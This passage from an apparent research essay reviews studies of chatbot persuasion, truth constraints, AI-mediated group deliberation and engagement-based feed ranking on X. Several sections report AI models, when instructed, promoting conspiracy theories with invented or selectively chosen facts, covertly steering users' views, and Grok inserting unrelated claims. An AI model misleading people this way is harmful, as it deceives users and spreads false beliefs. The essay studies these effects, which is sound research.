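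Participants in the quiz also grew warier. Claude's arguments for wrong answers became less effective with each question, while its arguments for right answers did not clearly weaken. But Liu and colleagues had warned everyone that their partner's advice might not be helpful, and people could sometimes catch mistakes on these questions. Users of an ordinary assistant may have less reason to be suspicious. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research in which people put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when the information was badly wrong.

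A warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the persuasive effect of the conversation they then had with a chatbot.

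It is unclear whether the warning would favour true claims. The conversations were about political opinions, which usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so they can't show whether people resisted false claims more than true ones. If the warning weakened a debunking conversation as much as a misleading one, people would become harder to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false ones. In an earlier debunking experiment, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, but that message did not suggest the AI might mislead them.

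### Making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate

Training a model to persuade may unintentionally make it less truthful if listeners are persuaded more by a larger number of claims and cannot check them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

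Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. But with this instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other instructions. Another method generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

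The most persuasive combinations of model and method made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16.0 percent inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 across all conditions.

The false claims were probably a side effect rather than the reason for the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Perhaps a model that keeps adding claims uses its best evidence first and then adds weaker material. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate and no less persuasive, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

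### What a truth constraint changes

Forbidding AI to lie made a large difference for conspiracy theories, even if lying adds little persuasive power. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues used ordinary GPT-4o again but added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Arguing for the theory: false claims | Arguing for the theory: belief | Arguing against it: false claims | Arguing against it: belief |
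|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| With truth constraint | 5.9% | +4.6 | 4.0% | −11.0 |

The constraint cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against it, because the debunking model had rarely relied on falsehoods before.

This also suggests why lying did not help in the political experiments. Both sides of a debate about taxes or housing have plenty of true facts to cite, so made-up claims add little to a model's case. Someone arguing that the moon landings were fake has far fewer true facts to use.

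The constraint worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. It often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, it promoted the theory but was only 64 percent as effective as without the constraint. Weaker arguments account for roughly 4 points of the total drop of about 7, and the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory account for about 3.

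The researchers recruited people for the two experiments separately, so this is not a randomised comparison, and participants in the third experiment were on average about eleven years younger. But if the younger group had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should have become much less effective too.

### Misleading with true facts

Even with the constraint, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points. The remaining false claims can explain only part of this rise. Among conversations that promoted the theories, belief still rose in the quarter with the most accurate claims, by 5.1 points in the third experiment and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two.

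A model can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Someone arguing for chemtrails could truthfully say that some aircraft trails last for hours, that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and that the US Army secretly sprayed a chemical over American cities in the 1950s. The argument leaves out that the trails are mostly ice crystals and last longer in cold, humid air.

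Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about a theory, of which 4 seem to support it and 16 count against it. If a model's answer includes only those 4, it contains no false statements, but a listener who takes them for a fair sample will conclude that all the evidence supports the theory.

Fact-checking each claim in such an argument would reveal no errors. A better constraint would apply to the conclusion as well as to each fact, for instance by requiring the model to mention the strongest evidence against its position. None of these experiments tested that instruction.

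### What people would post afterwards

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues comes closest to measuring what spreads. Before the conversation and again afterwards, 1,272 participants each wrote a social media post about the theory they were unsure of and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it publicly. For ethical reasons, the posts were not published.

Five language models classified each post as supporting or opposing the theory, without being shown which conversation its author had had. Their combined classification matched a human coder's for 87 percent of the 150 posts checked. The researchers counted people as willing to post in favour of a theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing the post above 50.

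Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, each with its developer's default safeguards. The instructions allowed all four models to invent evidence. After a model argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

The table shows what happened when the models had instructions to argue for the theory.

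| Told to argue for the theory | Tried to | False claims | Change in belief | Change in share willing to post in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | +4.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 points |

Claude, Gemini and Grok shifted beliefs about equally in both directions. On average, belief rose by about 20 points when they argued for a theory and fell by about 20 when they argued against it. None of the three increases in willingness to post was statistically significant, although Claude's and Grok's came close.

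When GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory, by contrast, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6 percent. Participants believed the theory less afterwards and were much less willing to post in favour of it, almost as if the model had been told to debunk it.

GPT-5.2 makes the overall comparison look more favourable to truth than it should. Debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as promotion did across all conversations, but only about three times as much in those where the model followed its instructions. The smaller ratio is the better guide to what would happen if someone deliberately chose a model that complies.

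Even a ratio of three could matter. For the three models that complied, promotion made an average of 7 in 100 more undecided people willing to post in favour of a theory. If promotion has that effect and debunking makes 24 in 100 unwilling, promoters would have to talk to more than three times as many people as debunkers do to cancel out the debunking, but people who run bots to spread a theory may well be prepared to do that.

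### Why did posts change less than beliefs?

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing false claims can damage their reputation. In support of this, debunking still had the larger effect on posts among participants whose beliefs had not moved in the model's direction. Someone might still suspect a plot but, after hearing the counterarguments, find it too embarrassing to post about.

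That seems to conflict with the headline experiments, where many people would have shared false stories they did not believe. Attention may explain the difference, since Pennycook and colleagues attributed about half of that sharing to inattention. After several minutes of discussing whether a theory is true, people find accuracy hard to ignore, whichever side the model took. That attention to accuracy would strengthen the effect of debunking and weaken that of promotion. The experiment had no comparison group that discussed something unrelated before writing a second post. Such a group could have tested this explanation.

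If attention is the main reason, the advantage may not extend to quick reposts, because participants had to write their own post, which takes more thought. The effect of the accuracy reminders on Twitter also depended on the type of sharing: they affected plain retweets but not posts with users' own words.

### Would people really post this way?

Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, found that willingness to share articles in a survey correlates with actual sharing on Twitter. But this correlation does not show that a conversation that lowers stated willingness by 24 points would lower actual sharing by a similar amount.

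Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Costello and colleagues reply that this should have affected beliefs and posts equally, yet promotion changed only beliefs. That is reasonable, but people may be more embarrassed to admit in a survey that they would spread a conspiracy theory than that they find it plausible. If so, they would under-report the effect of promotion on their posts.

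Researchers can measure real actions when the actions are harmless. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

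The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, these comparisons could have missed a moderate relationship. But giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters.

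This makes the small effect of promotion on posts less reassuring. The models in the conspiracy experiment were instructed to change beliefs, not to get participants to post. A chatbot instructed to mobilise people who already believe a theory might increase posting much more. A truth constraint might also be less effective against it, because urging a believer to act requires fewer factual claims than convincing a doubter.

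### Most people never have the conversation

All these experiments paid people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by an assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built the assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users had the assistant without this instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

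The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a broader measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Another reason is that a passing mention is a weak argument. Even among users the assistant did reach, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

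Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its assistant argue more often or more forcefully, but more users might then notice and leave.

Basic income is a policy, not a factual claim, so the experiment does not compare true claims with false ones. The difficulty it found applies to both. An assistant that tried to slip corrections of false beliefs into everyday conversations would have just as few openings. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more generally that there is so far no evidence that the persuasion found in studies is happening outside them. Covert campaigns would try to leave no such evidence, but the eight-week experiment gives a plausible reason why even determined ones might achieve little.

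### Who decides which side a model will argue?

An assistant is most likely to change someone's mind when that person raises the subject, for instance by asking whether a rumour is true. Whether the answer favours truth depends more on the model's constraints than on the user's ability to spot a bad argument. GPT-5.2 moved people away from conspiracy theories even when instructed to promote them. Three other leading models, given the same instructions and similar participants, moved people towards the theories.

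Developers can train models to turn down some persuasion requests. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation whose staff also worked on the conspiracy experiments, tested requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97 percent of conversations, so a safeguard against dangerous arguments does not necessarily stop a model from arguing for false claims.

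The company that runs an assistant can also change the assistant's instructions. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. These claims were easy to spot because users hadn't asked about South Africa. A slanted answer to a question about South Africa would be much harder to recognise, though outside auditors could find it by regularly asking the assistant the same questions and comparing its answers.

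People who run their own bots can pick whichever capable model has the fewest constraints, so strict rules at one developer won't stop them. Requiring a popular assistant to be truthful mainly protects the people who choose to ask it. Those who hear from someone else's bot have to rely on their own judgment, or on a correction that reaches them later.

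## Does AI-assisted deliberation move groups towards accurate beliefs?

A chatbot that debunks a false claim has to persuade each believer separately, but in a group, one member who knows that the claim is false can tell the others. Deliberation means exchanging reasons before settling on a view or decision, and AI systems can now help to run it. Some draft a statement that the whole group might accept, while others join a live chat to summarise the discussion or encourage quiet members to speak. Most studies of these systems measure agreement, which is a poor indicator of accuracy unless groups tend to agree on things that are true.

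### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the best-known of these systems and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how agreement can emerge from rational discussion. The system mediates by communicating with each participant privately, so participants never talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question.

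1. **Opinions.** Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving a view and the reasons for it.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes many possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's own paragraph.
4. **Aggregation.** Software treats the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election in which everyone counts equally. The method prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. Members then rank the leading candidates themselves, and one wins.
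5. **Critique and revision.** Each member privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements, members rank those too, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

DeepMind trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how those participants had ranked statements. It therefore optimised the whole system for endorsement, meaning how strongly members agree with the statement.

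### People liked the statements and agreed more

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member acted as the human mediator. These members were not professional mediators, but they received training and were promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

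Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of group members on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller side. A group of five scores 20 points when split three to two and 60 when split four to one, so one person changing sides can add 40 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

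Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups whose human mediator had written the better statement also seemed to converge, which suggests that mediation matters more than whether a human or an AI does it.

None of these results depends on whether a statement is true. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine cannot check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, but left out the stage in which such assemblies usually hear from experts.

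### How a false or empty statement can win

Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close their high street to cars. The next town did this last year and its shops earned more afterwards, but a rumour says they earned less. The machine has three candidate statements:

- **False:** "Shops in the next town lost money, so we should keep our street open to cars."
- **True:** "Shops in the next town made more money, so we should close our street."
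- **Vague:** "We all want safe streets and healthy shops, and the council should balance the two."

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who believe the rumour | False | Vague | True |
| One who is unsure | Vague | False | True |
| Two who know the figures | True | Vague | False |

The vague statement beats each of the others by three votes to two. Everyone can accept it, but it leaves out the fact they disagree about. Without the vague statement, the false one would beat the true one, also by three to two. If all five residents believed the rumour, the false statement would win unanimously, and a system designed to maximise endorsement would be working exactly as designed when it selected that statement.

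*Agora* (2026) describes an AI system for teaching people to find consensus. The system scores a statement's quality separately from its support because, according to its scoring guide, a vague statement like "the wage should be fair" can be popular but low in quality. The guide's criteria also include whether claims match the strength of the evidence cited for them, although a language model does the scoring.

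Endorsement penalises a false claim if enough members recognise that it is false. If each of five members independently has a 20 percent chance of knowing this, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one knows (1 − 0.8⁵), but only a 6 percent chance that a majority do. Accuracy then depends mostly on whether one informed person can change the group's statement.

The critique stage gives a lone member who knows the figures a chance to influence the group's statement. Tessler and colleagues used another language model to estimate how much weight minority opinions had in the statements. The minority made up 29 percent of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent after the critiques. The added weight would help a lone member who had made up the figures just as much as one who knew them.

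### Discussions with a right answer

Researchers can measure accuracy separately from agreement by giving groups a problem with a known solution. Two recent experiments added an AI facilitator to live text chats in which groups worked on a "hidden profile" task. In such a task, each member gets only some of the facts about several options, and those facts make a wrong option look best. The group can find the right option only by combining what its members know. The facilitator did not know the answer in either experiment.

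In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, often asking a quiet member by name to contribute. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. But 23 percent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human facilitators did not help groups choose the best city either.

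The groups mostly failed because of how they weighed the facts. If they had added up the good and bad points that members mentioned, 63 percent of the groups with an AI facilitator and 60 percent of those without one would have chosen the best city. Their choices followed the points about the city that had looked best at the start much more closely than the points about the city that was actually best.

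*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from 138 groups of three, each choosing a job candidate. GPT-5 read each new message and decided whether to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It wrote in the shared chat for some groups and in private messages for others. All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) with each kind of help, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 percent) without it.

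This facilitator might have succeeded because it argued for an alternative, which directly challenges an early favourite. But the experiment tested the three kinds of message together, and used a newer model and smaller groups than the earlier experiment.

Some of the gain may have come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Suppose 45 percent of groups without a facilitator were unanimous. Quadrupling the odds would raise that to about 77 percent, and the share of correct groups would rise from 32.6 to about 56 percent even if unanimous groups were no more likely to be right than before. If more than 45 percent were unanimous without a facilitator, better judgement would have to explain more of the gain. Groups with a shared facilitator did show some sign of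 better judgement, mentioning an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help.

So an AI may be able to make a group more accurate without having the answer. But every fact in these tasks was true, and in the second experiment members earned a bonus for agreeing on the right answer. In a discussion of a rumour, a facilitator that encourages everyone to share what they have heard would bring out false claims as well.

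### Feeling better informed

Participants' impressions are a poor guide to whether a facilitator has helped. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They mostly said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members did not contribute more equally. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened.

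There is no correct way to divide the money, so the shifts were not errors. But if people do not notice a facilitator influencing their donations, they may not notice one leading them towards a false claim either.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its participants talked through a policy with an AI before a live group discussion, and then reported how well they understood the policy. Someone can feel better informed after learning something false, so a test of factual knowledge would have been more useful.

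### Comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls

Another approach is to compare the influence of AI with that of the Deliberative Poll, a form of deliberation that many researchers already trust. A representative sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then states its views again. Earlier research has found that participants learn facts.

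*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, about some of these proposals or, in the control group, about travel. For each proposal, the study compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the change in the original poll.

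Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the conversations too. The control group did not show this pattern, so talking to a chatbot alone does not explain it. The six models had similar effects, even though participants found some more accurate and enjoyable than others.

The results of the chatbot conversations only partly matched those of the polls. Opinions became more alike in the polls but more spread out after the conversations, though the increase in spread did not differ significantly from the control group's. The gap between Republicans and Democrats narrowed in the polls but stayed about the same after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a person with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

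A match between opinion changes after chatbot conversations and those in a poll is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose support for nuclear power rises by one point in a poll because an expert corrects a common mistake about its emissions, and also rises by one point after conversations with a chatbot that invents a statistic. The two changes would match on the benchmark, which compares their direction and size but doesn't check the claims behind them. The persuasion experiments showed that people can change their minds a great deal without noticing that a chatbot's claims are false.

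Still, the comparison could reveal a model that consistently pushes people in a direction that informed discussion does not. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and point out that a model might sometimes differ from a poll because the model's influence is better.

### Objections to machine-made agreement

According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that participants may trust the Habermas Machine because it seems objective, without understanding design choices such as how it ranks statements. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the statements. If that made the statements seem neutral, readers might also be less inclined to question false claims in them. To test this, researchers could show people identical statements and vary only whether they are labelled as written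 by a machine or a person.

Other critics object to making agreement the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports Volpe's argument that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for good discussion and did not think discussion should be organised to produce it. Zaghouani also summarises Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that treating democracy's problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built the machine to produce convergence and then treated convergence as evidence of success.

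These are mainly arguments about democracy, but they matter for accuracy too. Someone who is right about a disputed fact adds to the disagreement at first, and rewarding agreement could lead a system to play down that disagreement.

Zaghouani proposes a broader score for choosing between candidate statements:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage of views + γ × minority representation − δ × erasure

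The Greek letters are weights that the participants would help to set, and erasure measures how far a statement leaves out important criticisms. The erasure term would penalise the vague statement about the high street, which ignores what the two informed residents said. But it would equally penalise a statement that left out the rumour, because the score has no term for truth.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), several of whom designed the machine, discuss some of the same concerns in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They presented the paper at a workshop in April 2025, before Cohen and Kugelberg's letter appeared. They say common ground can include a clear account of what people disagree about. In the high street example, the machine could write an accurate statement that both sides could endorse: "We disagree about what happened to shops in the next town, and the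 council should publish the figures."

They also accept that the original design did not address whether opinions were well informed, and suggest ways to change this. An AI could answer participants' factual questions from vetted sources or a web search. Participants could also challenge each other's claims in a side discussion modelled on Community Notes, and the system would show the group only the challenges that win broad agreement.

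These changes could make group statements more accurate, but the paper does not test them. An AI that supplies facts can only be as accurate as its sources, and Grok's record on breaking news shows how it can fail when sources are scarce. Requiring broad agreement before showing a challenge could also hide corrections on the most divisive subjects, as it does on X.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for an even more limited role, in which the AI finds agreement among statements people have written and doesn't write its own. This would prevent the model from adding false claims, though participants could still add them. The approach could be particularly good at correcting participants' mistaken beliefs about what their opponents think, because they can see how the other side voted.

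### From invited groups to strangers

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, were paid, and discussed a question the researchers had chosen. On social media, people can scroll past claims they doubt and repost claims they like without discussing them, and they rarely need to agree on anything. Some also belong to organised groups that want a particular claim to win, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to overlook this competition for power.

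None of these experiments tracked what participants later posted or shared. A group of five that reached an accurate conclusion about a claim would affect its spread only if members stopped sharing it or other people read the group's statement.

A more direct test would be to put the mediator into an existing online argument. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) examines whether language models can calm heated Reddit arguments, but not whether they make beliefs more accurate, and it uses recorded arguments with simulated replies. Simulated people may also be too agreeable. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares artificial groups with human ones on a logic puzzle and reports that the artificial groups overstate consensus.

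Community Notes already brings some elements of AI-assisted deliberation to strangers. X's collaborative notes come closest, because Grok revises them after volunteers' suggestions much as the Habermas Machine revises its statements after critiques. But few of those notes attract enough raters to appear. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem in experiments because the same five people are paid to stay until the end.

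## Can feeds rank posts by something closer to accuracy?

A feed's ranking software affects everyone who opens the app, not just the people who join a mediated discussion. It determines who sees a post, so it could change how far a claim spreads even if nobody writes a correction. In the cascade example from the beginning, showing the false claim to 90 readers per share instead of 100 would cut its average total from 10 shares to about 5.3.

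### How a feed scores a post

The description that X (2026) published with its code in May shows how the "For You" feed works. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A model adapted from Grok then uses the user's history to predict the probability of 15 reactions to each post, and adds them up:

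score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each w is a fixed weight, positive for likes, replies and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. After a few adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the highest-scoring posts appear first.

None of the 15 predictions is about whether the post is true, so accuracy affects the score only if readers react differently to true and false posts. Readers might report false posts, for example. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick analyses the code X released in early December 2026 and gives the weight of a like as 0.708 and that of a report as −234, so one predicted report cancels about 330 predicted likes. But the predictions are made separately for each reader, and someone who believes a rumour is unlikely to report it, so the rumour would lose the fewest points in the feeds of the people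 most inclined to believe it.

X is also working on models that predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). That might reduce the influence of quick reactions, but an absorbing false story can hold attention as well as a true one.

### Reversing the order of two posts

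Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply or repost a weight of 10. One post falsely says that the city has banned cars from its centre. Another correctly says that the city has closed one street. A third is an invented story about a lost dog that took a bus home.

| | False: cars banned | True: one street closed | False: dog on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 5% | 6% | 10% |
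| Chance of a reply | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Engagement score | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Estimated chance that the claim is true | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Engagement + 0.5 × accuracy | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Approval in the less favourable political camp | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Engagement + approval | 0.55 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The false post about cars ranks above the true one on engagement alone. Adding an accuracy term with a weight of 0.5 reverses their order, as would any weight above about 0.27 (0.19/0.7). Whoever chooses the weight decides how much engagement to give up for accuracy. The system would also need a neutral accuracy value for posts that make no factual claim, such as jokes and holiday photos.

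The last row uses bridging instead, which also puts the true post about the street above the false one about cars, without anyone judging which is true. But it puts the dog story first, because both camps enjoy it. Bridging helps accuracy only where people's disagreement is related to the facts.

### Where could an accuracy score come from?

The simplest accuracy signal for a feed to use is a correction that people have already approved. X doesn't demote posts that carry a Community Note, but it could. The earlier estimate was that, with AI-written notes in the system, notes cut reposts of misleading posts by 5.6 percent. If demotion halved the reposts that still happen after a note appears, the reduction would rise to 8.4 percent (0.28 × 0.4 × 0.75).

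A platform could also score a post's source. This works immediately, but a reliable newspaper sometimes makes mistakes, and an unknown witness may be telling the truth. X may already do a little of this, since Mick's list of things that count against an account includes a pinned post linking to a low-rated site.

Finally, a language model could read every post. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that uses such models to let people rerank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Accuracy is harder to score than most of these values because a model can recognise an insult from the words alone, but it has to look for evidence elsewhere to tell whether a city has banned cars. At Forethought's estimate of 1 to 10 cents per check, checking 10 million posts a day would cost $100,000 to $1 million daily. Checking only posts that have started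 to spread would be much cheaper.

### What X has tried

In June 2025 X began testing bridging on ordinary posts, as Axios first reported in *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). X used early likes to find posts that might appeal to people who usually disagree, then asked some Community Notes contributors with varied viewpoints to rate them. It aimed to develop an open-source algorithm to identify such posts. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help to spotlight posts.

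The test was meant to make conversations less polarised, not more accurate. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) objected that programmes of this kind share Community Notes' weakness on divisive misinformation. The two uses of bridging also differ, because contributors who rate a note consider whether it is a helpful correction, whereas people can like a post without thinking about whether it is true. X's May 2026 description of its ranking lists neither a bridging score nor an accuracy score.

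Language models have become much more important in X's ranking, mostly for purposes other than accuracy. In October 2025, Musk said Grok would read every post, more than 100 million a day, to match users with what they would find most interesting, Social Media Today reported. The code from May 2026 includes a service that reads posts to detect spam, sort them by category and enforce X's rules.

The newest labels are closer to what an accuracy score would need. Mick reports that a Grok-based check now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. If a post is labelled as fishing for replies, its predicted replies don't count towards its ranking, according to X's description in the code. Mick could not confirm that this is already in effect, because one switch is missing from the public code.

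X could likewise stop counting predicted reposts for posts with notes. In the example above, the false post about cars would then score 0.25 instead of 0.45, just below the true one.

### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers can rerank people's feeds without a platform's help by using a browser extension. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged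 feed.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer flagged posts, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

Of the eight signs the model looked for, biased evaluation of politicised facts was the closest to a judgment of accuracy. A post's tone doesn't determine whether it is true, so Piccardi and colleagues' results don't show whether participants saw fewer false claims. The researchers found no significant change in how often participants reshared posts, but they did not separate true posts from false ones.

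Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, over a period of six months:

- moving constructive posts up, as judged by Google's Perspective classifiers;
- doing the same while moving insults and outrage down;
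- replacing political posts with ones that GPT-4o judged to challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value, a form of bridging that needs no human raters;
- adding posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources.

Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. Separately, only the one that added news and the one that moved outrage down had statistically significant effects on polarisation.

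Stray and colleagues also tested whether people knew which recent political events had really happened. Each survey showed participants five headlines, two of which the researchers had altered to make them false. None of the five feeds, including the one with added news, significantly improved the answers. By contrast, following mainstream news accounts did help people in the Instagram and WhatsApp experiment described earlier. But five headlines are a rather crude test, and the extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

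Neither experiment measured exposure to false claims. Stray and colleagues point out that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy content, so reducing it may have little effect on the average person. But spread depends more on the few people who share heavily. The researchers recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw. Fact-checking a random sample of these from each group would show whether any of the feeds reduced exposure to false claims.

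Even then, reranking the feeds of a few thousand scattered people can't show how far a claim would spread if everyone's feed changed. Participants who never see a rumour can't repost it, but their friends may still get it from someone else. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects on polarisation, partly because people would adapt what they post. It could also have larger effects on accuracy, but only a platform could test that.

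### Who decides what is accurate?

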